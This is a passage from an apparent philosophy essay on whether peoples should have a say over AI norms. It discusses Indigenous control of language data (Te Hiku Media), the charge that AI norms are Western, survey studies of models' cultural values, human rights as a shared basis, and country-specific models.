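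Young describes her remedy as federalism, in the sense of "self-rule plus shared rule". Peoples live side by side, share rivers and labour markets, and can harm each other by running their own affairs. She thinks those whom a people's actions harm are entitled to negotiate with it, and that all the parties should belong to common institutions in which they have equal status. She would also have better-off members of the federation support the poorer ones. For the Tavi, that might mean money for a technician who can test what the tutor does. Without such a technician, a right to negotiate with the company would be of little use.

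### When a company's norms amount to rule

The legal scholar Abiri (2026) writes in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that AI systems "already govern", because they rank speech, filter applicants and decide what people are likely to find out. He thinks the companies that write the leading models' rules exercise public authority without the usual public authorisation. Meta imitated courts when it set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about Facebook posts, but he thinks AI companies cannot fix the problem this way, because careful procedures can justify how a company uses its power but not why it should have that power.

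This is a good point about Meta, but "govern" is too broad a word here. Newspaper editors also decide what people are likely to find out, and we do not usually say that they govern their readers. Abiri is also asking whether people regard a power as rightful, which is a sociological question. His evidence suggests that AI companies will meet resistance, but it does not settle whether those who resist are right that somebody has usurped their authority.

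Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, look more narrowly at American public bodies that use algorithms to allocate welfare, process immigration claims or control access to housing. They call these uses acts of rule and observe that the people affected have no real means of refusing them. They would let tribal governments, and even tenants' councils, accept or reject such tools within their own domains.

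Whether people can refuse does seem to make the difference. When Ilin asks a chatbot on her phone about a job, she can ignore the answer or ask another company's model. Her grandmother can't do either when she applies for a carer's allowance, because the only welfare office that pays it uses a model to check the forms. By default, the model treats unpaid help from relatives as a reason to doubt that an applicant needs support. It flags her form because Ilin cooks for her, and the clerk, who has two hundred forms to get through, rejects whatever it flags.

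The company may still not be ruling her. The office chose the model, and if its staff tested the default, know how to change it and sometimes overrule it, then the office rules through the model, much as it does through a printed form. The company rules in any serious sense only if the office cannot see the default, change it or find another supplier. A company's norm thus amounts to rule when the people subject to it cannot decline it and the public body that uses it cannot alter it. Both conditions can be met to different degrees. For example, a court that uses a model to translate testimony may be able to check the translation against a human interpreter's when the witness speaks Spanish, but not when the witness speaks Tavi.

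A minority's own state may also be the outsider. If the national ministry buys the tutor and requires Tavi schools to use it, the ministry has taken the decision from the council, and the council's main complaint is against the ministry.

### Indigenous peoples and the control of language data

Young recommends treating the claims of Indigenous peoples as the normal case of self-determination. Almost none of these peoples want a separate state, and most live in small communities scattered among other people. They want a say over land and resources, not only control over schools and festivals. Kuokkanen and Maddison (2025), in *Reclaiming democracy through Indigenous self-determination*, describe the claim as one to both autonomy over internal affairs and participation in the wider society.

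Both sides appear in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four later changed their position. Article 3 states that Indigenous peoples have the right to self-determination, and several other articles make this right more specific.

| Article | What it provides | An AI case it might cover |
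|---|---|---|
| 4 | Self-government in internal and local affairs, and means of paying for it | A community's rules for an assistant in its own offices |
| 14 | Control of their own educational systems, in their own languages | An AI tutor's rules in Indigenous schools |
| 18 | A part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose | National rules on AI in courts or welfare |
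| 19 | States must consult them to obtain their free, prior and informed consent to laws and administrative measures that may affect them | A ministry's order to use a particular model |
| 31 | Control over their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and oral traditions | Recordings and stories that companies use as training data |

The Declaration does not bind states as a treaty would. Article 19 puts the duty to consult on states, so it would apply to a ministry that installs an AI tutor in Indigenous schools but not to OpenAI when it revises its Model Spec.

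The best-known claim of this kind against AI companies comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked people to read phrases aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and within ten days about 2,500 people had recorded some 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition. It shares the data only under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires users to respect Māori values, use the data only in ways the speakers agreed to, and pass the benefits back to Māori.

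In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on audio from the internet, including 1,381 hours in Māori. In early 2023 members of Te Hiku's team objected that OpenAI had used the language without the consent of the people it belonged to, and they called this further colonisation. They also found that Whisper handled Māori badly. But their main objection, about consent, would apply even to a perfect recogniser, which would be a gain for Māori speakers according to Kymlicka's argument from culture.

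Whisper does not rule anyone, because it is a tool that a Māori speaker can decline to use. Taking recordings without permission is also closer to taking property than to governing. Te Hiku's claim therefore fits Article 31 and Young's point about resources better than it fits Stilz's account of institutions. The claim is about what goes into a model, and someone could accept it without thinking that Māori should decide how the model answers questions about medicine.

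Such claims are hard for cosmopolitans to answer because of the history behind them. New Zealand schools punished children for speaking Māori, and in the 1860s the government confiscated land from whole tribes. Nobody chooses to be born Māori, but the government took things from people because they were Māori, so membership is relevant to what it should return. Similarly, if a thief robs every house in one street, a family's address is relevant to who gets the money back, even if the family lives there by accident. The charge that membership is arbitrary assumes instead that being born Māori has no bearing on what others owe a person.

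Conquest also makes the New Zealand state's claim to govern a Māori person look at least as accidental as her tribe's. The state's authority over her ancestors rested partly on war, and in the Māori text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, the chiefs kept their authority over their lands and treasures. A cosmopolitan may object that her tribe should not decide who governs her, but the same objection seems to apply to the state that would govern her instead.

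Stilz argues that a history of conquest matters when it leaves a people reasonably unable to affirm the state, even after the state has reformed. She compares this to a woman who may reasonably want to end her marriage to a man who used to drink, even though he is now sober and loving. She stresses that conquest alone doesn't settle the matter, because nearly every state began with one. France conquered Languedoc in the thirteenth century, and nobody thinks it has to give the region up.

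Margalit and Raz take a narrower view, on which a group that is not a majority in any territory has no right to self-determination, although others should consider its interests. They also think that a people driven from its land can lose its claim over time, to protect innocent people who live there now. Māori make up fewer than one in five New Zealanders and are a majority in only a few districts. But the right Margalit and Raz discuss is mainly a right to a state, which few Māori seek. Control over recordings of a language would not force anyone to move or live under a new government, so the interests of present inhabitants count for much less against it.

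A cosmopolitan could respond to all this by compensating individuals, since individuals suffered the punishments and lost the land, and their descendants are poorer as a result. Money could make up for some of it, but these people also lost the power to run their common affairs, and payments to individuals cannot restore that. It seems that a cosmopolitan who takes this loss seriously has to accept some collective authority as the remedy, because that is what the individuals lost. So for Indigenous peoples, the premise that self-determination cannot justify a say looks doubtful, even if only individuals matter in the end.

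### Contested boundaries and internal majorities

Any collective claim raises the question of who belongs to the collective. Margalit and Raz concede that a vote cannot settle which group should vote. Stilz's example of Hawaii shows the difficulty. American planters overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, but she thinks the case for independence later lapsed because an overwhelming majority voted for Hawaii to become an American state. Yet the ballot did not offer independence, and Native Hawaiians were by then a minority of the voters, like the Libyans in the referendum where French voters outnumber them.

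Te Hiku faces a smaller version of the problem. It serves the tribes of the far north, but people speak Māori throughout New Zealand and in Australia. A Māori programmer in Sydney might want to publish recordings of her grandmother for anyone to use. It is unclear whether she needs permission, and from whom. States also have disputed borders and citizens abroad, so unclear boundaries do not defeat the whole claim. But they force a developer that wants consent to choose whom to ask, and it will be tempted to choose whoever is likely to agree.

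Cosmopolitans also point out that a people's self-rule may give some of its members very little freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan thinks it is false that people who take part in a democratic decision govern themselves, because the majority governs them. Miller, in *Nationality and Cultural Pluralism*, grants that national identities usually show the influence of the dominant ethnic group. He wants citizens to revise them in an open conversation in which no voice is privileged, but minorities may have to take part in that conversation in another group's language.

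The same worry arises within Indigenous politics. *It's about all relations*, an article on Indigenous feminist theory, accepts the case for political autonomy but argues that a focus on keeping the state out leaves other forms of domination in place, including internal domination that marginalises Indigenous women and LGBTQ+ people. If the Tavi council told the tutor never to report a father without the elders' approval, the children would be worse off than under the company's rule.

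Young's version answers this best, because she opposes domination within a people just as she opposes domination from outside. She would let outsiders intervene only after a common process in which the peoples concerned take part, and a company acting alone does not meet that condition. Stilz puts basic rights before affirmation when the two conflict. Article 44 of the Declaration guarantees its rights equally to men and women, and Article 46 requires respect for everyone's human rights. Nadia's government, which punishes dissent, could not use either philosopher's argument to defend the rule that assistants must refuse to help her.

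### A people's own affairs and everyone's

The cosmopolitans' best reply is that self-rule covers only a people's own affairs, and a universal AI norm by definition concerns all peoples. How strong this reply is depends on the kind of say a people wants.

It does not count against a people's power to adapt models at home. The argument from self-determination supports that power most strongly in schools, courts and welfare offices, which people cannot avoid and which they sustain together. The Tavi council should be able to decide whether the tutor alerts the head teacher or the national service first, provided that someone who can protect the child is told quickly. The council has a much weaker claim to control the chatbot on Ilin's phone, because nobody rules her when she uses it, and the council would be ruling her if it took control. The argument therefore conflicts with the usual assumption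 that a people's claim is strongest over the products most of its members use.

Miller gives little support to the claim that peoples should share in deciding universal norms, since he speaks of matters that primarily concern one community. Young gives a better argument for it. If the companies' common rules set the conditions under which every school system works, then no people can secure its self-rule alone, and each needs a part in making those rules. This applies to rules about when a company may change a model that public bodies depend on, or what it must ask before it trains on a people's recordings. It does not obviously apply to a rule about what to tell someone with a fever. Young would also give the peoples equal status in the common body, and a cosmopolitan will object, as before, that this gives an Icelander far more influence than an Indian.

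A veto over universal norms has the least support, because a people that objects to rule by outsiders cannot consistently claim the power to impose such rule on others. If Nadia's people had a veto, Joana would have the same complaint against them that the Tavi have against the company.

Refusing to take part is different because it doesn't decide anything for people elsewhere. The Tavi council can keep a tutor out of its schools, and Te Hiku can withhold its recordings. Refusing is harder to separate from deciding for others once a company has trained on the recordings. To remove their influence, the company might have to retrain a model that people use worldwide, and the burden would fall on users who had no part in taking the recordings. Te Hiku could reasonably ask for payment and control over future use instead, but it would be accepting a substitute for consent that nobody sought.

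## The charge that universal AI norms are Western values

Members of Te Hiku's team accused OpenAI of colonisation because of how the company had obtained recordings of Māori. Other critics make a similar charge about the rules that models follow. They argue that the norms companies present as universal are the values of Europe and North America, so a model that applies them everywhere spreads one culture's morality to everybody else. If they are right, the cosmopolitan objection fails at its fifth premise, that some norms can apply to all users without imposing one culture's values on the rest.

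### Origin, content and power

People who call a norm Western may be making any of three claims:

- *Origin.* People in the West first formulated the norm.
- *Content.* The norm favours Western ways of living over others.
- *Power.* The norm spread because Western governments and companies were strong enough to spread it.

A norm can come from one culture without favouring that culture's way of life. The rules of football come from England and spread partly through the British Empire, but few people think they favour English ways of living.

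Where a norm comes from does not by itself count against it. If models should tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, it does not matter who first wrote that rule. A norm's origin can still be a reason for suspicion, because people who have only met others like themselves may overlook something. But examining how the norm affects people who live differently is the way to settle that suspicion.

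A norm's content counts against it when the norm serves people worse because they live in a non-Western way, and nobody can give them a reason for this that they could accept. The default advice that discussed Ilin's salary and ignored her grandmother is a mild example. Favouring some lives over others is not enough to make a norm objectionable, because every rule does that. A rule against forced marriage, for instance, is bad for parents who want to force their daughters to marry.

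The norm that would help Nadia leave her religion is different. It puts her freedom ahead of her community's wish to keep her, so it isn't neutral. But Nadia is no more Western than her neighbours, who can go on practising their faith. The norm favours one side of a dispute within her country, and calling that side Western assumes that the people there who agree with her don't really belong.

The fact that a norm spread through power does not show that the norm is mistaken. In 1851 the British navy bombarded Lagos, giving the suppression of the slave trade as a reason, and ten years later Britain annexed the town. The annexation was wrong, but so was the slave trade. Using power to spread a norm does count against the authority of those who impose it, and it may be a reason to give others a share in the decision.

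Cosmopolitans can make this complaint too. Kant, whose ideas many of them draw on, limited cosmopolitan right to hospitality, which lets foreigners visit a country and offer to trade. In *Cosmopolitan Right, Indigenous Peoples, and the Risks of Cultural Interaction*, Waligore (2009) points out that Kant condemned European empires' treatment of Indigenous peoples. He argues that Jeremy Waldron's attempt to expand Kant's idea would weaken this criticism, and that Indigenous peoples may sometimes refuse extensive contact with other cultures. On that reading, a company may offer its model to the Tavi but may not arrange things so that they have to take it.

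### Mutua and the decolonial critics

In *Savages, Victims, and Saviors*, the legal scholar Makau Mutua (2001) argues that human rights are usually presented as a story in which non-Western states and cultures are the savages, the people who live under them are the victims, and Western governments and organisations are the saviours. American University's *Rethinking Human Rights Politics* (2025), an interview with the human rights scholar Shadi Mokhtari, gives the example of American leaders who pointed to the plight of Afghan women to justify war. In a 2002 book, Mutua argues that the whole body of human rights norms, though well meant, is a Eurocentric construct for remaking non-Western societies.

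Nadia's case fits Mutua's pattern uncomfortably well. It has a cruel state, a woman in danger and an assistant from San Francisco that tells her what her own people will not. It leaves out people in her country who already help others leave, and believers there who think faith compelled by threats is worthless. A company that saw only these three characters would probably give her worse advice, because it would not think to consult the people who know which officials read whose messages.

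This is a good criticism of how outsiders see the problem, but it does not show that Nadia should go without the information. Mutua does not want to abandon universal norms either. He calls for a human rights corpus that is truly universal, "multicultural, inclusive, and deeply political". His complaint is mainly about content and power, and his remedy is a universal norm that more of the world has helped to write.

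Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, apply a related body of theory to technology. They use "coloniality" for the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, such as whose knowledge counts and whose labour is cheap. They suggest that technology corporations resemble the metropoles (centres of power) of the old empires, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. In their view, AI systems inherit values and institutions from the past that nobody now questions.

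One of their examples is an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It relied on how much each patient's care had cost, and it turned away African-American patients at a higher rate than white patients. The people who chose this measure may have intended no harm. The example is convincing because it identifies who was harmed and what they lost, and it would be just as convincing if the algorithm had come from Nairobi. It also shows that such harm can occur within a single country.

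Mohamed and colleagues distinguish several meanings of decolonising knowledge. On a "decentring" view, it means that a people stops imitating the West and builds on its own traditions. On an "additive-inclusive" view, it means keeping existing knowledge but making room for alternatives, and on an "engagement" view, it means examining whom the existing methods leave out and whose interests they serve. Only the decentring view clearly calls for each people to have its own AI norms. A developer could act on the other two by revising one set of norms with help from many more people.

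They also admit that talk of centres and peripheries can reduce people's lives to "the West and the rest", and warn against speaking for the oppressed. Both dangers apply to AI norms. Such talk would place both Nadia and the officials who enforce the law against leaving at the periphery, although the officials have a great deal of power over her.

### Sen and Taylor on who owns a norm

In the 1990s, leaders such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore argued that "Asian values" put order and discipline ahead of individual freedom. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied that most of the world's people live in Asia and that no set of values separates them from everyone else. Asian traditions, like European ones, contain arguments for both authority and freedom. Plato and Augustine were no more liberal than Confucius, who advised officials to tell a ruler the truth even if it offended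 him. Sen thinks the idea that *everybody* is owed freedom is fairly new everywhere.

One of Sen's examples fits Nadia's case. In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was still active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar, a Muslim with mostly Hindu subjects, declared that anyone could convert to any religion they pleased. Akbar was an absolute ruler, and his decree is little evidence of what Nadia's compatriots believe today. But it makes it hard to argue that the freedom to change religion is a Western invention.

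The history of the Universal Declaration is mixed in the same way. Charles Malik of Lebanon worked to include the freedom to change religion in Article 18. Saudi Arabia objected to that clause and abstained in the final vote in 1948, while Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended it with a passage from the Quran. Yet only four African states then belonged to the United Nations, including South Africa under its new apartheid government. So the claim that the values are Western in origin is at best half true of human rights, while the complaint about who had the power to take part is largely justified. The claim about origin is much closer to the truth for a company's model specification, which its own staff write.

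The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor asked how people with different outlooks could agree on human rights without anyone forcing them. He separates a norm of conduct from the legal form it takes and from the philosophy used to justify it. Western lawyers tend to express norms as rights that an individual can insist on or waive, and Western philosophers justify them by human dignity or autonomy. Taylor describes reformist Buddhists in Thailand who reach similar norms from non-violence and from the belief that each person is responsible for her own enlightenment. He thinks people can agree on the norms first and understand each other's reasons later.

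This suits AI quite well, because a model can tell Nadia the penalty for leaving her faith without endorsing any theory of freedom. The model has a harder task when her brother asks why he should put up with her decision. A lecture on autonomy may mean nothing to him, but the Quran's statement that there is no compulsion in religion might matter. A model that can explain several traditions well could offer him a reason he recognises, provided it also tells him how scholars disagree about the verse.

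But Taylor's consensus has to be unforced. If Kazanistan adopts a company's norms because its hospitals cannot run without the company's model, it has given in to pressure, even if it would have agreed to the same norms freely. So a developer cannot answer the complaint about power by pointing out that every country has signed its contract.

### Whose opinions models resemble

Whether models favour Western ways of living is partly an empirical question, and most researchers have approached it by giving models opinion surveys. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked one of Anthropic's models 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. On average, the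 model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Asking it how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers towards that country's, but sometimes by relying on a stereotype. For example, about 31 per cent of Russians, and the same share of Americans, said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8 per cent of the time by default and 73.9 per cent of the time when asked to respond as a Russian.

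*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023, later extended to newer models) placed five of OpenAI's models on a well-known map of cultural values that covers 107 countries and territories, using their answers to ten questions about matters such as religion, trust and abortion. One axis runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10.

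Telling GPT-4o which country to answer for reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the match for 71 per cent of countries and territories. The distance fell to 0.36 for Jordan, but for Finland the instruction made the model's answers much less like those of Finns, raising the distance to 2.43.

Nobody at these companies wrote a norm telling models to answer surveys as Finns do, though. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested had been trained partly on principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and on others that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. But its training text was mostly English, and the people who rated its answers were mostly North Americans. In this case the written norms were more international than the model's behaviour, so critics who want to change that behaviour may gain more from new data and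 new raters than from new rules.

### How steady the measurements are

Later work has made these results harder to interpret. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or having the model reply with a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than a typical difference between countries. The researchers also told models to answer as people from particular countries. Even with the better of two prompts, the models' answers were on average nearly twice as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other.

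This looks inconsistent with the improvement Tao and colleagues found. Different measures may explain the discrepancy, since a model can be close to Jordan on a two-dimensional map and still get many individual questions wrong.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined an earlier result that GPT-4o valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. The earlier researchers had made the model choose between two countries every time. When Khan and colleagues used a scale with a neutral option, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison. A test could therefore be designed to make the model look either biased against the West or perfectly impartial.

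Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map study with twelve models, including four from China and one built for Arabic speakers. Ten of them answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in the self-expression half. That half also contains several Latin American countries, so a position there is not necessarily Western. The Arabic model could not be placed because it refused to say how proud it was of its nationality.

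To find out how much of this was noise, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation when the same prompt is repeated + variation when it is reworded) ÷ variation between models

The noise was larger than the differences between models in 49 of 117 combinations, or 42 per cent. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings.

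These figures are a good reason not to call one model Dutch and another Swiss, but a weaker reason to doubt that models lean in a common direction. If twelve models all lean the same way, the variation between them is small, which by itself raises the ratio. The changes of tone also moved the models further towards self-expression on average. But Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, and most of their models were small or old. They suspect that the lean reflects the survey as much as the models.

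Other findings also complicate the charge of Western bias. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reviews studies in which models usually resembled Western countries, but mentions one in which GPT-4's answers matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models placed different countries close together, near the middle of most scales. Flattening the differences between cultures is a different problem from favouring the West, though the two can look the same to a user in Jordan. The map itself could also be called culturally biased, since *GYROval* (2026) points out that its axes come from one research tradition and order societies in a contestable way.

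If models do share an outlook, "Western" may be the wrong name for it. Durmus and colleagues tested a model on a survey question about whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, whereas 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of people in Turkey and 83 per cent of people in Russia had chosen it. On this question, the model was much further from Americans than Americans were from Turks. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a model that always uses the language of rights, inclusion and tolerance may reflect the professional norms of educational and technological institutions. A factory worker in Ohio might find that outlook as foreign as a farmer in Jordan does.

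Europeans complain as well. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels quotes Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, who says that French and American values differ in "subtle but important ways".

### Advice on family and work

People rarely ask a chatbot survey questions, such as how much it trusts strangers, so the advice it gives is a better test of its values. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or report a relative. The study covered ten countries. For the United States, he asked in English without naming the country. For each of the other nine, he asked in English with a sentence naming the country, and in a local language with and without that sentence. Two other AI models rated each of the 840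 answers from 1 (centred on the group) to 5 (centred on the individual).

| Country | Gap between the models' advice and the survey benchmark |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | +1.85 |
| India | +0.82 |
| Germany | +0.68 |
| Japan | −0.43 |
| Average, all ten countries | +0.76 |

A positive number means the advice was more individualist than the country's survey answers. Germany's gap is nearly as large as India's, so even on these figures the models do not simply give everyone Western advice. The gaps were largest for questions about marriage and women's careers. When a user asked whether to challenge a manager, the models' advice was slightly more deferential than the benchmark.

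There is little reason to trust the size of these gaps. Jeripity Venkata compared advice on arranged marriage with a survey item that he labels as an attitude to divorce, which is a different subject. Some of his labels also look wrong. He lists items 71 and 75 of the World Values Survey as measures of deference to authority and views on gender roles, but in the questionnaire they cover confidence in the government and in universities. If he used those items, the benchmark does not measure what he says it does.

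Comparisons between one model's own answers avoid this problem. When the user named her country, Claude's advice was more group-centred in her own language than in English, while Gemini's was more individualist and GPT-5.4's did not clearly change. So if a Hindi speaker in Delhi switches from English to Hindi, Claude's advice may give more weight to her family and Gemini's may give less. This difference looks more like something neither company decided than the imposition of a single culture.

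A model that matched each country's average would not obviously be an improvement. If most people in Nadia's country think that women should obey their fathers, a model tuned to the survey would tell her to obey hers. The claim about content is strongest where a model ignores something that matters to the person asking, as with Ilin's grandmother, and where it works worse in that person's language or blurs what is particular to their culture, as the writing assistant did when it made Diwali sound like any other festival. Evidence that a model's answers differ from what most people in that person's country think supports the claim much less.

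### Human rights as a common basis

Developers need norms from somewhere, and a company that picks its staff's favourite moral theory invites the charge of imposition. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, propose human rights instead. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who builds an AI system gives it some values, whether or not they say so.
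2. People around the world disagree deeply about morality, so it is unfair to build in one group's doctrine.
3. It is fairer to use values that people can accept for their own different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus.
4. Human rights come closest to this. They have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, and movements from Indigenous campaigns to the Arab Spring have claimed them.
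5. Therefore AI systems should respect human rights, and companies should use them in ways that strengthen those rights.

They propose only that AI ethics requires respecting human rights, not that human rights cover all of it. Rights may offer little guidance on collective goods or animals, for example.

Prabhakaran and colleagues answer the objection that rights are relative to culture with Jack Donnelly's idea of "relative universality", which holds that rights protect people from dangers created by modern institutions, and that those institutions now exist nearly everywhere. A secret police force with access to everyone's messages, for example, is as dangerous in one culture as in another. They also address the objection that rights are a tool of empire. They agree that Western states have used rights selectively, but reply that anti-colonial movements also used them to resist outside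 control.

Their reply answers the charge well on origin and fairly well on content. It answers less well on power, because a company that adopts the Universal Declaration on its own initiative still decides alone what the Declaration implies for a chatbot.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who worked on this proposal, had set out the idea of a global overlapping consensus for AI in 2020, partly because he doubted that a global technology could easily follow separate rules in each society. He was hopeful about human rights as a basis for that consensus but saw a trade-off. Duties not to harm people have wide support but give a model little guidance, while duties to provide things like health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat people, so someone has to work out what those rights require of a machine.

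Gabriel was more doubtful about the codes of AI ethics that companies and governments had published. A review of 84 of them found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but differed on what these meant and to whom they applied. Companies had written many of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America had contributed little. He concluded that it might be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI.

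An interview study gives this doubt some support. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica and New Zealand, to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context". Many described privacy as something that families or communities hold together, and one complained that privacy law recognises only the individual. The experts tended to understand fairness as access, so that a service nobody can afford is not fair, however evenly it treats its users. One Zambian participant said that people judge whether a practice is good by whether it fits Western values.

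The study is small, and its question practically invited people to describe cultural differences. A slip also makes some answers hard to place, since a remark about Māori families carries the number of a participant listed in the table under Bangladesh. The experts were discussing ethical frameworks, not how chatbots answer. Still, what Oguine and colleagues call "translation gaps" are a problem for the consensus Taylor hoped for, in which people accept the same norm for different reasons. If a developer in California and an elder in Nadia's town both endorse "privacy" but mean different things by it, they haven't accepted the same norm.

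The difference could matter a great deal to Nadia. Suppose her family shares one account, and her father asks the assistant what she has been asking about. If privacy belongs to each person, the assistant should not tell him. If it belongs to the family, he may have a right to know. The developer has to choose between these interpretations, because "respect privacy" is compatible with both. Refusing to tell him is the more individualist choice, but it also keeps Nadia safe, and that reason does not depend on Western values.

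So the fifth premise seems true of some norms, but worldwide agreement can show this for only a few of them. Almost everyone can accept that models should not help a torturer and should get urgent medical facts right. The freedom to leave a religion has support in every major tradition, yet Nadia's government rejects it and many of her compatriots may too. A cosmopolitan who rests her case on consensus must either drop that norm or decide, as Rawls did, which peoples' disagreement counts. She would do better to argue that the norm is justified by what it does for people in Nadia's position, and admit that some of their neighbours will disagree.

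### When governments make the charge

Governments have used the charge for decades. In 1993, Asian governments meeting in Bangkok declared that human rights were universal but that the world must bear in mind regional particularities and different cultural backgrounds. In the week before, Asian activists meeting in the same city had declared that universal standards are rooted in many cultures. The difference between the two declarations is some evidence for Sen's view.

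In 2020 the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong warned that culture can become an excuse in AI governance. An official may say that the local culture does not value privacy, and so loses nothing under surveillance, or that it holds a conflicting value, such as trust in a strong state. But Wong also criticised advocates of human rights in AI for paying too little attention to cultural differences, which leaves the subject to people who want to abuse it.

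The Chinese investor Kai-Fu Lee gave a version of the second excuse. When Gardels asked him whether censorship would distort China's models, Lee said that cultures with different values will censor different things, and compared Chinese limits on criticism of the Party with Western sensitivity about race and gender. The comparison leaves out the people in Shanghai who would like to criticise the Party, and who belong to Chinese culture as much as the censors do.

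China's official complaint about global AI is more careful. In 2026 President Xi Jinping called for a just and equitable system of AI governance that would help countries of the Global South build up their own technology, according to *Ai for the common good* (2026), a Dublin sociologist's column in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. The sociologist objects that a few corporations in powerful countries control the most advanced systems, and asks which societies can shape the standards. Neither Xi's reported remarks nor the column describes AI norms as Western.

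The complaint is therefore about power, and it is largely correct about that. A Zambian has no more influence over OpenAI's rules than Nadia has. But she has no influence over Chinese companies' rules either, and the column names China as one of the two leading centres of AI. Its suggested remedy, more shared computing and more models that reflect different languages and priorities, would help her whether or not the content of existing norms is flawed.

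If the Chinese government went further and rejected universal norms as Western, its own rules would do badly on the same tests. They require models to uphold "core socialist values", which draw on the ideas of Karl Marx, a German who did much of his writing in London, so the government could hardly object to Western origins. The rules also favour one political outlook over every other, including outlooks that many Chinese people hold. A Tibetan student who asks a Chinese model about the Dalai Lama could make most of the same complaints about Beijing that Beijing makes about Silicon Valley.

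## Whether globally deployed models strengthen the cosmopolitan case

Complaints about Beijing and Silicon Valley are common because companies in China and the United States make most of the models that the rest of the world uses. Cosmopolitans may think this reach strengthens their case. Countries have always had different laws and schools, but until recently nobody had to decide what a single adviser should tell people in nearly all of them. If one model answers both Nadia and Joana, it can seem natural for one set of rules to cover both answers, and odd for either woman's people to write those rules.

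### Dividing AI by country

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, first considers the opposite proposal, that an AI system should follow the principles of justice its own society endorses. He finds this appealing and points out that Americans already judge parole algorithms by their own legal system's idea of fairness. But he gives three reasons for wanting more global principles. First, some societies support oppressive practices, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how people there use AI. Second, even decent societies come into conflict when their moralities differ. Third, advanced AI "may well be a global technology" that is hard to divide by country. He compares it to the Internet, whose basic design still matters everywhere, although governments and providers have changed how it works in different places.

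Gabriel's claim about splitting up AI was a cautious prediction, and by late 2026 it looks wrong about most of what users notice. A company can copy a finished model, post-train the copy on a few thousand sample answers and run it for one country, while everyone else keeps the original. Methods that adjust only a small share of the model's internal numbers keep the cost low. The company can also leave the model unchanged and vary its system instructions by the user's location. OpenAI has published rules for local versions, which suggests it can make them. Developers also face different laws. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, compares six jurisdictions and finds a different philosophy behind the rules in each, from the European Union's protection of fundamental rights to China's concern with social stability.

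Open-weight models are even easier to divide. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run and retrain them. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it or make them follow the developer's specification. Gordon (2026) writes in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that a growing number of powerful Chinese models are free to download, and that countries can add their own "local spin" to models from elsewhere.

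Gordon also describes national and regional efforts. The telecoms company Indosat is building a model for Indonesian languages, and South Korea's government is sponsoring a competition to build the best Korean one. In Hong Kong, the company Votee AI sells a model that works in Cantonese. Its founder, Pak-Sun Ting, says it cost about $250,000 to train, whereas the largest American developers spend tens of billions of dollars. For the Tavi, the imaginary people of 200,000, that would be $1.25 per person.

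The Tavi should not rely on that figure, because it comes from someone who is selling a model. Ting says that governments do not need the most powerful models, and Gordon does not report how well Votee's performs. The Tavi may also find it harder to get enough text than enough money. Developers consider the available text in Cantonese and Korean insufficient, even though each language has around 80 million speakers. The Tavi might have a few hundred books and the archives of one radio station.

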